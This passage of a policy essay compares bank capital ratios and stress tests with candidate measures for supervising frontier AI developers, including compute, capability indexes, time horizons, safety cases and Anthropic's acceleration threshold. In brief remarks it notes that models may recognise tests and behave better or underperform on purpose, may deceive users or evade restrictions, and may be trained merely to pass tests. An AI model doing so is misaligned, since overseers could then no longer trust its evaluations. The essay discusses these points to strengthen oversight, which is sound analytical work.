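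Good staff would offer little protection against pressure from above. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. Tarullo thinks the reasoning probably extends to the FDIC and the OCC. The Federal Reserve may be exempt, but the Court declined to say that Congress could give it new powers with little connection to monetary policy. A new AI supervisor would therefore probably answer to the President wherever Congress put it.

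Wills's reply does not address this problem, and careful hiring cannot solve it. Congress could require supervisors to give written reasons for every binding measure, and could make any delay of a release expire after 30 days unless a judge extended it. Judges would need access to secret evidence and expert advice, and they might defer to the agency too readily. Even so, a company could take its case to someone other than the officials who had stopped it.

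A less serious objection is that flexible oversight can leave companies unsure how to comply. Wills accepts this, but he points out that supervisors can start with informal guidance and go easier on companies that are open with them. His reply largely succeeds, because the alternative is often a detailed rule that no longer fits the technology, which also leaves companies guessing. The Federal Reserve's requirement that findings be written plainly would reduce the uncertainty further. Developers would also need to know how long a review could take, since a company can plan around a three-week wait more easily than an open-ended one.

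Supervisors may also gradually take on more than Congress intended. An agency created to prevent biological attacks could move on to misinformation, then to copyright and jobs. Wills answers that the law should define the scope clearly, focus on the most serious risks and leave other matters to other regulators. But he also wants supervisors to discover risks that nobody can yet describe. A short list of permitted subjects would stop them from looking for such risks, while a broad phrase like "safety and soundness" could come to cover almost anything.

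Congress could let the agency's supervisors ask about any risk that a developer's models might pose, but allow them to issue binding orders only on a short list of harms, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. If supervisors found a serious danger outside the list, they could warn the company and ask Congress to add it. Congress might take too long, so the law could also allow a single emergency order, lasting perhaps 60 days, for a danger that nobody had foreseen.

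## What capital and liquidity ratios do for a bank supervisor

An examiner who thinks a bank holds too little capital can point to a ratio that the bank calculated under the same rules its rivals use. The ratio is a proxy for the bank's risk of failure, which nobody can measure directly. The main ratios measure the capital that absorbs a bank's losses and the assets it could quickly turn into cash.

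### The main ratios

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts. It belongs to the shareholders, who therefore bear losses before depositors do. The most important capital ratio compares common equity, the form of capital that absorbs losses most reliably, with assets weighted by risk:

Risk-weighted capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the usual American weights: 0% for government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most company loans. A bank with assets of $1,000 billion might look like this:

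| Asset | Amount ($ billion) | Weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Company loans | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 700 |

If the bank has $63 billion of common equity, its ratio is 63 ÷ 700, or 9.0%. If some companies then default and the bank loses $14 billion, both its capital and its loans fall by that amount, and the ratio drops to 49 ÷ 686, or 7.1%.

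Every large American bank has the same minimum capital ratio, 4.5%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), each must also hold a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, and the eight global systemically important banks must each meet a surcharge of at least 1.0%. If the bank in the example is one of those eight and has the lowest possible buffer and surcharge, it needs 8.0%. At 7.1%, it is above the minimum but below the full requirement, so the rules automatically restrict its shareholder payouts and discretionary bonuses, as Banking Exchange's *Fed to introduce capital restrictions on large banks* explains.

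The bank could get back to 8.0% by raising about $5.9 billion from shareholders. It could also replace $73.5 billion of company loans with government bonds, which would restore the ratio without new capital but leave companies with less credit.

The leverage ratio ignores risk weights:

Leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total assets

Tier 1 capital is common equity plus a few similar instruments, such as some preferred shares. If all of the example bank's Tier 1 capital is common equity, its leverage ratio before the loss is 63 ÷ 1,000, or 6.3%. This ratio matters most when the risk weights are wrong. A bank that owned only government bonds would have no risk-weighted assets, so the first ratio would not require it to hold any capital, however much it had borrowed. Large banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, which adds some off-balance-sheet commitments to the denominator.

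A strict leverage ratio has the drawback of requiring banks to hold as much capital against safe assets as against risky ones. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) gives this as the reason for loosening the standard for the largest banks from April 2026. The agencies wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop to the risk-weighted ratio, which would normally be the tighter constraint.

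A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if it runs out of cash. The liquidity coverage ratio deals with that danger:

Liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflows in a 30-day stress

If a bank's business customers have $400 billion on deposit and would withdraw 15% of it in a crisis, the bank would have to pay out $60 billion. With $72 billion of easily sold assets and no other cash flows, its liquidity ratio is 120%. If the customers would in fact withdraw 30%, the bank would have to pay out $120 billion, and its ratio would be 60% with the same assets and deposits.

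Regulators set the withdrawal rates that banks must assume when calculating the liquidity coverage ratio. Banks choose their own rates for internal liquidity stress tests, so Federal Reserve examiners reviewed those assumptions in late 2025. The official rates can also be wrong. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in a single day, although it did not have to meet the ratio.

| Ratio | Minimum | With buffers, for the eight US global systemically important banks |
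|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 4.5% | From 8.0% (State Street) to 11.8% (Morgan Stanley) |
| Supplementary leverage ratio | 3% | 3% plus half of the surcharge based on the bank's Basel score; no more than 4% for insured subsidiaries |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 100% | No separate buffer |

The leverage buffer figure comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025). The capital figures may soon change, because in March 2026 the agencies made a second full attempt to adopt the 2017 international standards, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The proposal would cut capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%, according to 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to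 finish the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

### Stress tests

A capital ratio describes a bank's current condition, while a stress test estimates what that ratio would be after a specified shock. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession, uses its own models to project each bank's losses and income over a little more than two years, and finds the lowest level the ratio reaches.

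The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) uses a scenario in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. It projects that the 32 banks tested would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the 4.5% minimum.

The projected fall helps set each bank's requirement for normal times. The stress capital buffer equals the fall in percentage points plus four quarters of dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If the test projected the $14 billion loss for the example bank, the ratio would fall by 1.9 points. Planned dividends of $4 billion would add 0.6 points, bringing the sum to just under 2.5%, so the floor would apply. A $28 billion loss would lower the ratio by 3.8 points to 5.2%. The buffer would then be 4.4% and the full requirement 9.9%.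 Because the bank's actual ratio is 9.0%, it would face payout limits immediately, before any of the projected losses had happened.

Banks have fought over how the Federal Reserve produces stress test results because so much depends on them. Critics argued that the scenarios and models were in effect binding rules, which an agency may normally adopt only after public comment, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). Industry groups sued in December 2024. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the existing buffers until 2027. On 30 September that year, it voted 6–1 to seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The averaging starts in 2028.

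The Federal Reserve expects the changes to its stress test to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much affecting their overall level. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set requirements. He wants supervisors to use it flexibly instead, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

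Appel is right that the two uses conflict. A bank that must meet a legal requirement can fairly ask how officials will calculate it, but a test meant to uncover unknown weaknesses works better if the bank cannot prepare for it. Supervisors could keep the published test for setting requirements and run others, with different scenarios and no automatic consequences, to decide what to examine.

The published scenario leaves gaps. Juan Matias De Lucchi, who wrote the Levy Economics Institute paper, objects that it always pairs a recession with falling interest rates. In the 2026 scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds dropped to 2.3%. He argues that the test counts the extra income banks earn when rates are high but not the damage high rates do to the value of their assets, and that this helps explain why the projected fall in the capital ratio shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in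 2026. If later tests showed larger falls, averaging two years' results would slow the rise in banks' buffers. If the example bank's result went from 1.9 points one year to 3.8 the next, its buffer would be 3.4% with averaging instead of 4.4%.

### Five jobs of a ratio

Supervisors use ratios to compare banks and to notice trouble early. Ratios can also trigger action automatically, limit the supervisor's discretion, and let outsiders check both the bank and its supervisor.

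Supervisors can use a ratio to compare banks because it adjusts for size and every bank calculates it from the same definitions. They can also look at the parts of a bank's capital requirement to see why it needs that much capital. JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley have almost the same requirement, 11.5% and 11.8%, but for different reasons. JPMorgan has the lowest possible stress buffer and the highest surcharge, 4.5%, because its failure would do the most damage. Morgan Stanley has a smaller surcharge, 3.0%, and a stress buffer of 4.3%.

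A falling ratio gives supervisors early warning. If a bank's capital ratio drops from 13% to 11% in a year, they can ask why while the bank still meets every requirement. But the warning comes later if the bank puts off admitting that its borrowers are in trouble, because it will report a healthy ratio for longer.

The clearest automatic trigger in American law is prompt corrective action, which Congress created after hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s. It sorts insured banks into categories by capital. As a bank drops through the categories, its supervisor must take some measures and may take others. A bank whose risk-weighted ratio is under 4.5% is undercapitalised, and has to submit a plan to rebuild its capital and limit its growth. A bank under 3% is significantly undercapitalised and faces harsher restrictions. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets,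 the agency must normally place it in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

Such a rule helps most when officials are tempted to wait. Closing a bank brings certain and immediate blame, while giving it another six months might save it or might double the eventual loss. But the rule has no effect until the ratio falls below the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank appear to have met their capital requirements for most of the period before they failed in 2023, with one possible exception, according to Tarullo.

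Ratios limit a supervisor's discretion in both directions. The supervisor cannot quietly excuse a well-connected bank with a capital ratio of 4%, and a bank at 14% has a strong reply to an examiner who simply feels it should hold more. The supervisor can still object to how the bank manages its risks, but needs other evidence to do so.

Published ratios let outsiders check a bank's condition even though supervisory ratings and findings are secret. The Federal Reserve publishes stress test results for individual banks, which anyone can compare with the banks' accounts. Outsiders can also use these figures to judge the supervisor. If a bank's ratio had fallen for two years before officials acted, Congress and the press could ask why they had waited.

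These functions interfere with each other. The more that depends on a ratio, the more a bank gains by improving the number instead of reducing its risk.

### How banks make risk look smaller

International rules adopted in the 2000s let banks with approved models estimate the risk of their own loans. A lower estimate meant a lower risk weight, and so a lower capital requirement. In 2007, Germany began letting banks choose between their own models and a more traditional method, according to the Cato Institute's summary of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

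Because banks moved to the new method at different times, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) were able to study its effects using German data on individual loans. *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks systematically understated risk, and that the banks with the most to gain did so more. An earlier version of the paper puts the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is large for company loans. If a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default and 2% do, its losses will be about twice what it planned for.

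Borrowers sometimes default more often than anyone could have expected, especially around a financial crisis. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing banks that lent to the same company through the same syndicate, a group of banks that share one large loan, so the borrower's true risk is the same for each bank. Banks with less capital nevertheless reported lower risk. The pattern held after accounting for lasting differences between banks, so it does not simply reflect some banks always being more optimistic. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate reduces required capital more or is harder to disprove.

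Estimates from poorly capitalised banks also explained the interest rates on the loans less well. This suggests that the figures the banks sent to regulators left out information that mattered for pricing.

Plosser and Santos report in a working paper that estimates of default probability differ by up to one percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%. According to slides on the same research, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, the bias can cut risk-weighted assets by up to 20%. A cut of that size would lower the example bank's risk-weighted assets from 700 to 560 and raise its capital ratio from 9.0% to 11.3%, with no change in its loans or capital.

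Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found similar behaviour in trading, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three times a year. When a bank's equity fell, its actual losses exceeded that figure more often in the following quarter. Supervisors can check these trading estimates against each day's results, whereas a bank's estimate for a five-year loan may take years to prove wrong.

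Together, these studies show that banks' estimates are biased toward lower capital requirements, though none shows that a particular banker lied. The bias is larger when a bank is short of capital, which is when its supervisor most needs accurate estimates. Supervisors can see several banks' estimates for the same borrower, so they can use Plosser and Santos's method to guard against this bias. The leverage ratio also helps because it doesn't depend on a model.

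### Losses the ratio leaves out

A bank can report a misleading capital ratio while following every rule. When interest rates rise, the market price of older bonds falls because buyers can get new ones that pay more. A bank that says it will hold a bond until it matures may still value it at roughly what it paid. The bond's risk weight also stays the same, since it depends on the type of asset, not its price.

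If the example bank's $100 billion of government bonds would now sell for only $85 billion, the bank can still report a capital ratio of 9.0%. But if depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell the bonds, it must record the $15 billion loss it had already suffered, which reduces its capital to $48 billion and its ratio to 6.9%.

Something similar happened to Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. It had disclosed the lower market value of its bonds in its published accounts, so supervisors could see the problem without special access. Tarullo notes that the panic then spread to banks with similar features, including large unrecognised losses on securities.

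Counting such losses immediately would expose weak banks sooner, but it would also make the ratio jump with every move in interest rates. A bank might then cut its lending because of a loss that would disappear if it held the bond to maturity. Agarwal and Schaefer study this trade-off in a model of the banking system in which high interest rates are most dangerous when many borrowers are also defaulting. That combination is close to the recession that De Lucchi says the official stress test leaves out.

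The Risk.net analysis *Basel III endgame* finds that regional banks would lose out under the March 2026 proposal because their capital ratios would have to include unrealised losses on some of their securities. The largest banks already count such losses on bonds they classify as available for sale. Losses on bonds that a bank promises to hold to maturity would still not count, so a supervisor would need to ask what those bonds would sell for today and how likely the bank is to need the money.

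### Supervision before ratios

Bank supervision is much older than binding capital ratios. State governments began supervising banks in the early 1800s and the OCC began in 1863, but Tarullo dates the first binding American capital rule to 1985. Until the 1980s the agencies used capital ratios only as rough guidelines. If a bank fell below the guideline, supervisors paid closer attention and decided whether to act. They could also judge a bank too risky even if it met the guideline. In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed on the first international minimum, 8% of risk-weighted assets, with capital defined more broadly than common equity.

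For more than a century, examiners relied mainly on a bank's records and their own judgement. They counted its cash, read its loan files, considered whether borrowers could repay and assessed its managers. They also checked some fixed numbers, but these measured something narrower than the bank's overall health. For example, a national bank that issued its own notes had to back them by depositing government bonds with the Treasury. An examiner could verify the deposit and still know little about the quality of the bank's loans.

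The third premise of the case for supervising AI developers, that the things supervision depends on can exist for AI, therefore does not require a binding ratio from the start. Bank examiners did begin with some advantages that AI supervisors lack. They could measure losses in dollars, and so many banks failed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that examiners could learn to recognize a bad loan book before the bank failed. But without a binding ratio, a banker who thought an examiner's demand was unreasonable had no agreed number to appeal to, and neither did a member of Congress who thought the examiner had been too lenient.

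## What could stand in for ratios at an AI developer

A supervisor of frontier AI developers would start roughly where the OCC's early examiners did, with access to the firm but no agreed number for its safety. Several existing measures of AI could partly stand in for bank ratios. The best developed of these test how capable a model is, which is easier to measure than how much harm it might do.

### Why AI has no capital ratio

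Bank losses are measured in dollars, so a supervisor can add a loss on mortgages to a loss on bonds and compare the total with the bank's capital. An AI model might help someone shut down a hospital's computers, leak private messages or start an epidemic, and there is no accepted way to add these harms together. Courts and insurers put prices on injuries and deaths, but most people would not accept any price for humans losing control of AI systems altogether, the outcome that worries many AI researchers most.

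Bank supervisors can also learn from thousands of bank failures. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, but a few years without one is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 45% every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going five years without one. The chance also changes with each more capable model, so experience with older models may not apply to newer ones.

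A bank's capital absorbs its losses. An AI developer could set money aside to compensate victims, but that would not undo a harm such as an epidemic. The developer's closest equivalent to capital is its safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests. A supervisor can track a bank's capital as losses reduce it, but could not track safeguards the same way. A filter is no weaker after blocking 10,000 requests, yet one new way around it can make it almost useless overnight.

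Tests of AI can also change the behaviour they measure. An examiner's inspection does not change a bond's value, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse than it can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limits of its assessment of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended). The company's models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes.

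### Compute, indexes and time horizons

The table gives rough scores to seven possible measures on the five jobs that ratios do for a bank supervisor.

| Measure | Comparing firms | Early warning | Automatic trigger | Limiting discretion | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly | Partly | Well | Well | Partly |
| Composite capability index | Well | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
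| Time horizon | Well | Well | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Capability threshold | Badly | Partly | Partly | Badly | Badly |
| Rate of misaligned behaviour | Badly | Partly | Badly | Badly | Partly |
| Quantitative risk model | Badly | Partly | Badly | Badly | Partly |
| Safety case | Badly | Partly | Badly | Partly | Partly |

Training compute is the best trigger. A company can estimate it before a run begins, and a law can attach a duty to a figure such as 10^26 without asking officials to judge anything. Its weakness is that models can improve for other reasons, as o1-mini did in 2024, and a supervisor who watched only compute would miss such improvements. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster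 growth in training compute was not the cause.

A composite capability index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit this relationship:

Expected score = S(k × (capability − difficulty))

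S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and k describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The index can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

The same formula shows why an index loses precision as models improve. Suppose k is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one that is 10 points more capable should score 73%. But if a model is 40 points above the benchmark's difficulty, another 10 points raises its expected score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A few badly written questions could hide a difference that small. Developers and testers therefore need a constant supply of harder benchmarks, and each replacement is a new source of dispute.

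The choice of metric matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. If an index triggered a legal duty, the law would have to name the index in advance, or each side would choose the one that suited it.

Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured in hours of skilled human work. A supervisor who learns that a model's time horizon has risen from 3 hours to 27 can ask which of the company's controls still work when a model can do that much work unattended.

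It is difficult to find tasks that are hard enough. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks as a quick way to set an upper limit on what it could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR reported that it could not set the limit with these tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic as well as the tests, and wanted more of both before it would be confident.

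METR later added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The expanded tests did not solve the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from these November tests that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. METR did find some work that models still do badly. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

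These failures are informative, but a time horizon is still not an upper limit. By definition, the model completes half the tasks of that length, and it will complete some that are much longer. Longer tasks are also more expensive to calibrate. Timing a skilled person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and a 270-hour task would take nearly seven weeks. METR's November tests included tasks whose length it had estimated rather than timed, which saves money but adds another source of error.

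### Thresholds, behaviour and estimates of harm

Compute, indexes and time horizons don't establish how much capability is too much. Developers have tried to answer this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards or further assessment are needed. A developer might set one at the point where a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds resemble the capital levels at which American supervisors must act against a failing bank.

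But each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them. According to the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic had changed two of its thresholds since its previous report, one for automating AI research and the other for novel biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but a bank cannot revise its own minimum capital ratio. A supervisor comparing two developers would also first have to work out whether their thresholds meant the same thing.

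Another approach measures how often a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving a user or evading a restriction. This is closer to what a supervisor wants to know, but a low rate in tests can still mean many failures in use. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, its true rate could be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that takes 50 million actions a day could misbehave 15,000 times a day. Most of those cases might be trivial, and the rate alone would not identify any serious ones.

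Companies can also train models to do well on the tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for all ten categories of failure it worked on, including privacy violations, without making them less capable. If the training removed the underlying faults, that is a real improvement. But a developer with a bad score could also raise it quickly, and a supervisor would need fresh tests to find out whether the model behaved better elsewhere.

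A quantitative risk model estimates the harm itself by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Nuclear engineers use this method to estimate how often a reactor core will suffer serious damage. Suppose 20 groups a year want to carry out a biological attack, 10% of them seek an AI model's help, 5% of those get past the safeguards, and 2% of those succeed. The expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years.

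If each of the three percentages could be three times too high or too low, the estimate ranges from about one attack every 19 years to one every 13,500 years. A nuclear engineer can narrow such a range with records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for the steps in an AI catastrophe. The steps may also depend on each other, since a group skilled enough to get past the safeguards is probably more likely to succeed. A risk model is most useful for showing which number matters most. Here, halving the share of groups that get past the safeguards would halve the estimated risk, however uncertain the total.

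A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It does not need a final number. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August report comes close to a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment the company has not noticed is very unlikely, and that the company has considered the right threats. Some claims rest on others. For example, four separate arguments support the claim about unnoticed misalignment, including one from experience with earlier models and one from the company's tests.

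This makes disagreement more precise, because a reader who thinks models often recognise tests can see which claims that would weaken. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report, which used a staff survey to argue that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged that the report had not established it.

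Reading a safety case takes much less work than checking the evidence behind it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. A supervisor could also ask for the records behind each claim. A safety case would give an AI supervisor a good list of questions, but it would not set a cutoff at which the supervisor had to act.

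### The acceleration threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is closer to a bank's minimum ratio than most AI measures are, because it contains a number. Under its safety policy, the company meets the threshold if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the pace has doubled if the company makes two years of normal progress in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely. The company can meet this part of the threshold by observing or expecting such a pace.

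The August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, although Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version, which METR read, was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

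METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approached the question with newer data. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The calculation divides the recent rate of improvement by an earlier one:

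Acceleration = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

METR's main estimate was 1.9, as when an index that used to rise 10 points a year now rises 19. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

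The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that including models from every developer reduced it to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included newer models that Anthropic used internally. He writes that someone looking only at the public models could have argued that there had been one large jump and no lasting change of pace.

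The baseline is just as debatable. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. If the index now rises 20 points a year, a baseline of 10 points a year gives an acceleration of 2.0, while a baseline of 12 gives 1.7.

METR subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. That could satisfy Anthropic's rule, which requires AI to be a substantial cause of a doubling, but not a rule that required AI to cause the whole doubling.

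Other indicators give much larger numbers because they measure researchers' productivity rather than how fast models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from the increase in merged code that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

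Controlled experiments would be more convincing. In early 2025 METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. But METR (2026) reported in February that its follow-up had become unreliable. Lower pay had affected who took part, and METR could not measure working time properly when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

A 12-fold gain for researchers is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose better methods normally bring two-thirds of the progress and extra compute one-third. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers'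 labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase about sixfold (2.5 squared). Cotra's range is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. According to a document dated the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though that judgment was somewhat uncertain.

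Suppose a bank has to keep its capital ratio above 8.0% and reports 8.1%. Like Anthropic in August, it is barely on the right side of the threshold, so saying it is "above the requirement" would be true but unhelpful. But the bank calculates its ratio under detailed rules, and its supervisor can recalculate it. If the ratio's margin of error were proportionally as wide as METR's interval, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.4% to 11.9%, and no supervisor could tell from that whether the bank was in trouble.

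The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. A bank that falls to 7.9% faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. Anthropic's policy sets out plans for when its threshold is met, including keeping fuller records of important development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Yet when the company announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications", and outsiders could not identify a specific step it now had to take.

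Anthropic had good reason to count expected progress. Benchmark scores rise only after faster research has produced better models, so a company that waited for them would act late. Bank stress tests are similar in that they can raise a bank's requirement for losses that have not happened. Anthropic also deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before its current models required it to, which few banks would do with a capital ratio. But the Federal Reserve writes the stress test scenario and makes its own projections, whereas Anthropic relied on its own forecast and did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

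### Whether measures or supervision should come first

The lack of good measures has led people to opposite conclusions about oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the debate has moved too quickly to checking companies' claims about loss of control, because those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled way to test whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to pass. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, by forming hypotheses about risk and testing them as scientists would, after which common standards could follow.

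Some advocates of supervision argue that the lack of measures is a reason to prefer it. A fixed rule needs a number, so not having one hampers rule-making more than it hampers a supervisor, who can read internal documents, question staff and change her mind. These advocates also argue that waiting for better measures would leave the most dangerous period without oversight.

The history of banking gives each side some support. American supervision operated for more than a century before the first binding capital ratio in 1985, so officials can start work without one. But they gathered evidence in a standard form long before then. From 1869, national banks had to report their condition on past dates chosen by the Comptroller, which made it harder to tidy up their accounts in advance. Common standards came after decades of these reports, much as Cotra would expect.

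But that history is less reassuring for AI, because examiners learned partly from bank failures, which the country could survive. An AI supervisor cannot plan to learn from pandemics or loss of control. It would have to rely on smaller incidents and deliberate experiments, which is close to the work Cotra describes.

The lack of measures also makes it harder to judge supervisors. If an official delays a model for three months and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or was unnecessary. Flexibility lets a supervisor act despite this uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. The lack of measures therefore weakens the case for fixed rules without showing that supervision would work.

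The two positions conflict mainly over what should happen in the meantime. Cotra's argument is strongest against asking evaluators to certify that a company is safe, which nobody can yet measure. It is weaker against giving officials a legal right to information, because without one a company can decline to produce evidence that makes it look bad. A supervisor could require every developer to run the same experiment and hand over the results, which would supply the comparable evidence Cotra wants. That information would help create better measures, and some powers to stop a company could wait until those exist.

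### What a first usable measure would need

A first measure for AI supervision could cover only part of the risk. The company must not be able to change the measure's definition, and outsiders would have to be able to recalculate it from the original records. It should also have a margin of error and a threshold that triggers a specific action.

The acceleration factor could meet some of these conditions. A law could fix the benchmarks, the baseline period and the date on which an internal model counts, such as the day most employees could first use it. Lawmakers would still face a difficult choice about the margin of error. If action were due as soon as any part of the interval passed 2, METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 would trigger it. If the whole interval had to be above 2, the company could continue without taking action. The earlier trigger makes sense for a minor precaution, such as an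 extra examination, and the later one for a disruptive step, such as halting a training run.

A more modest measure might work sooner. Supervisors could calculate how much of the work that AI models do unattended inside a company takes place under a functioning monitoring system:

Monitoring coverage = monitored hours of unattended AI work ÷ all hours of unattended AI work

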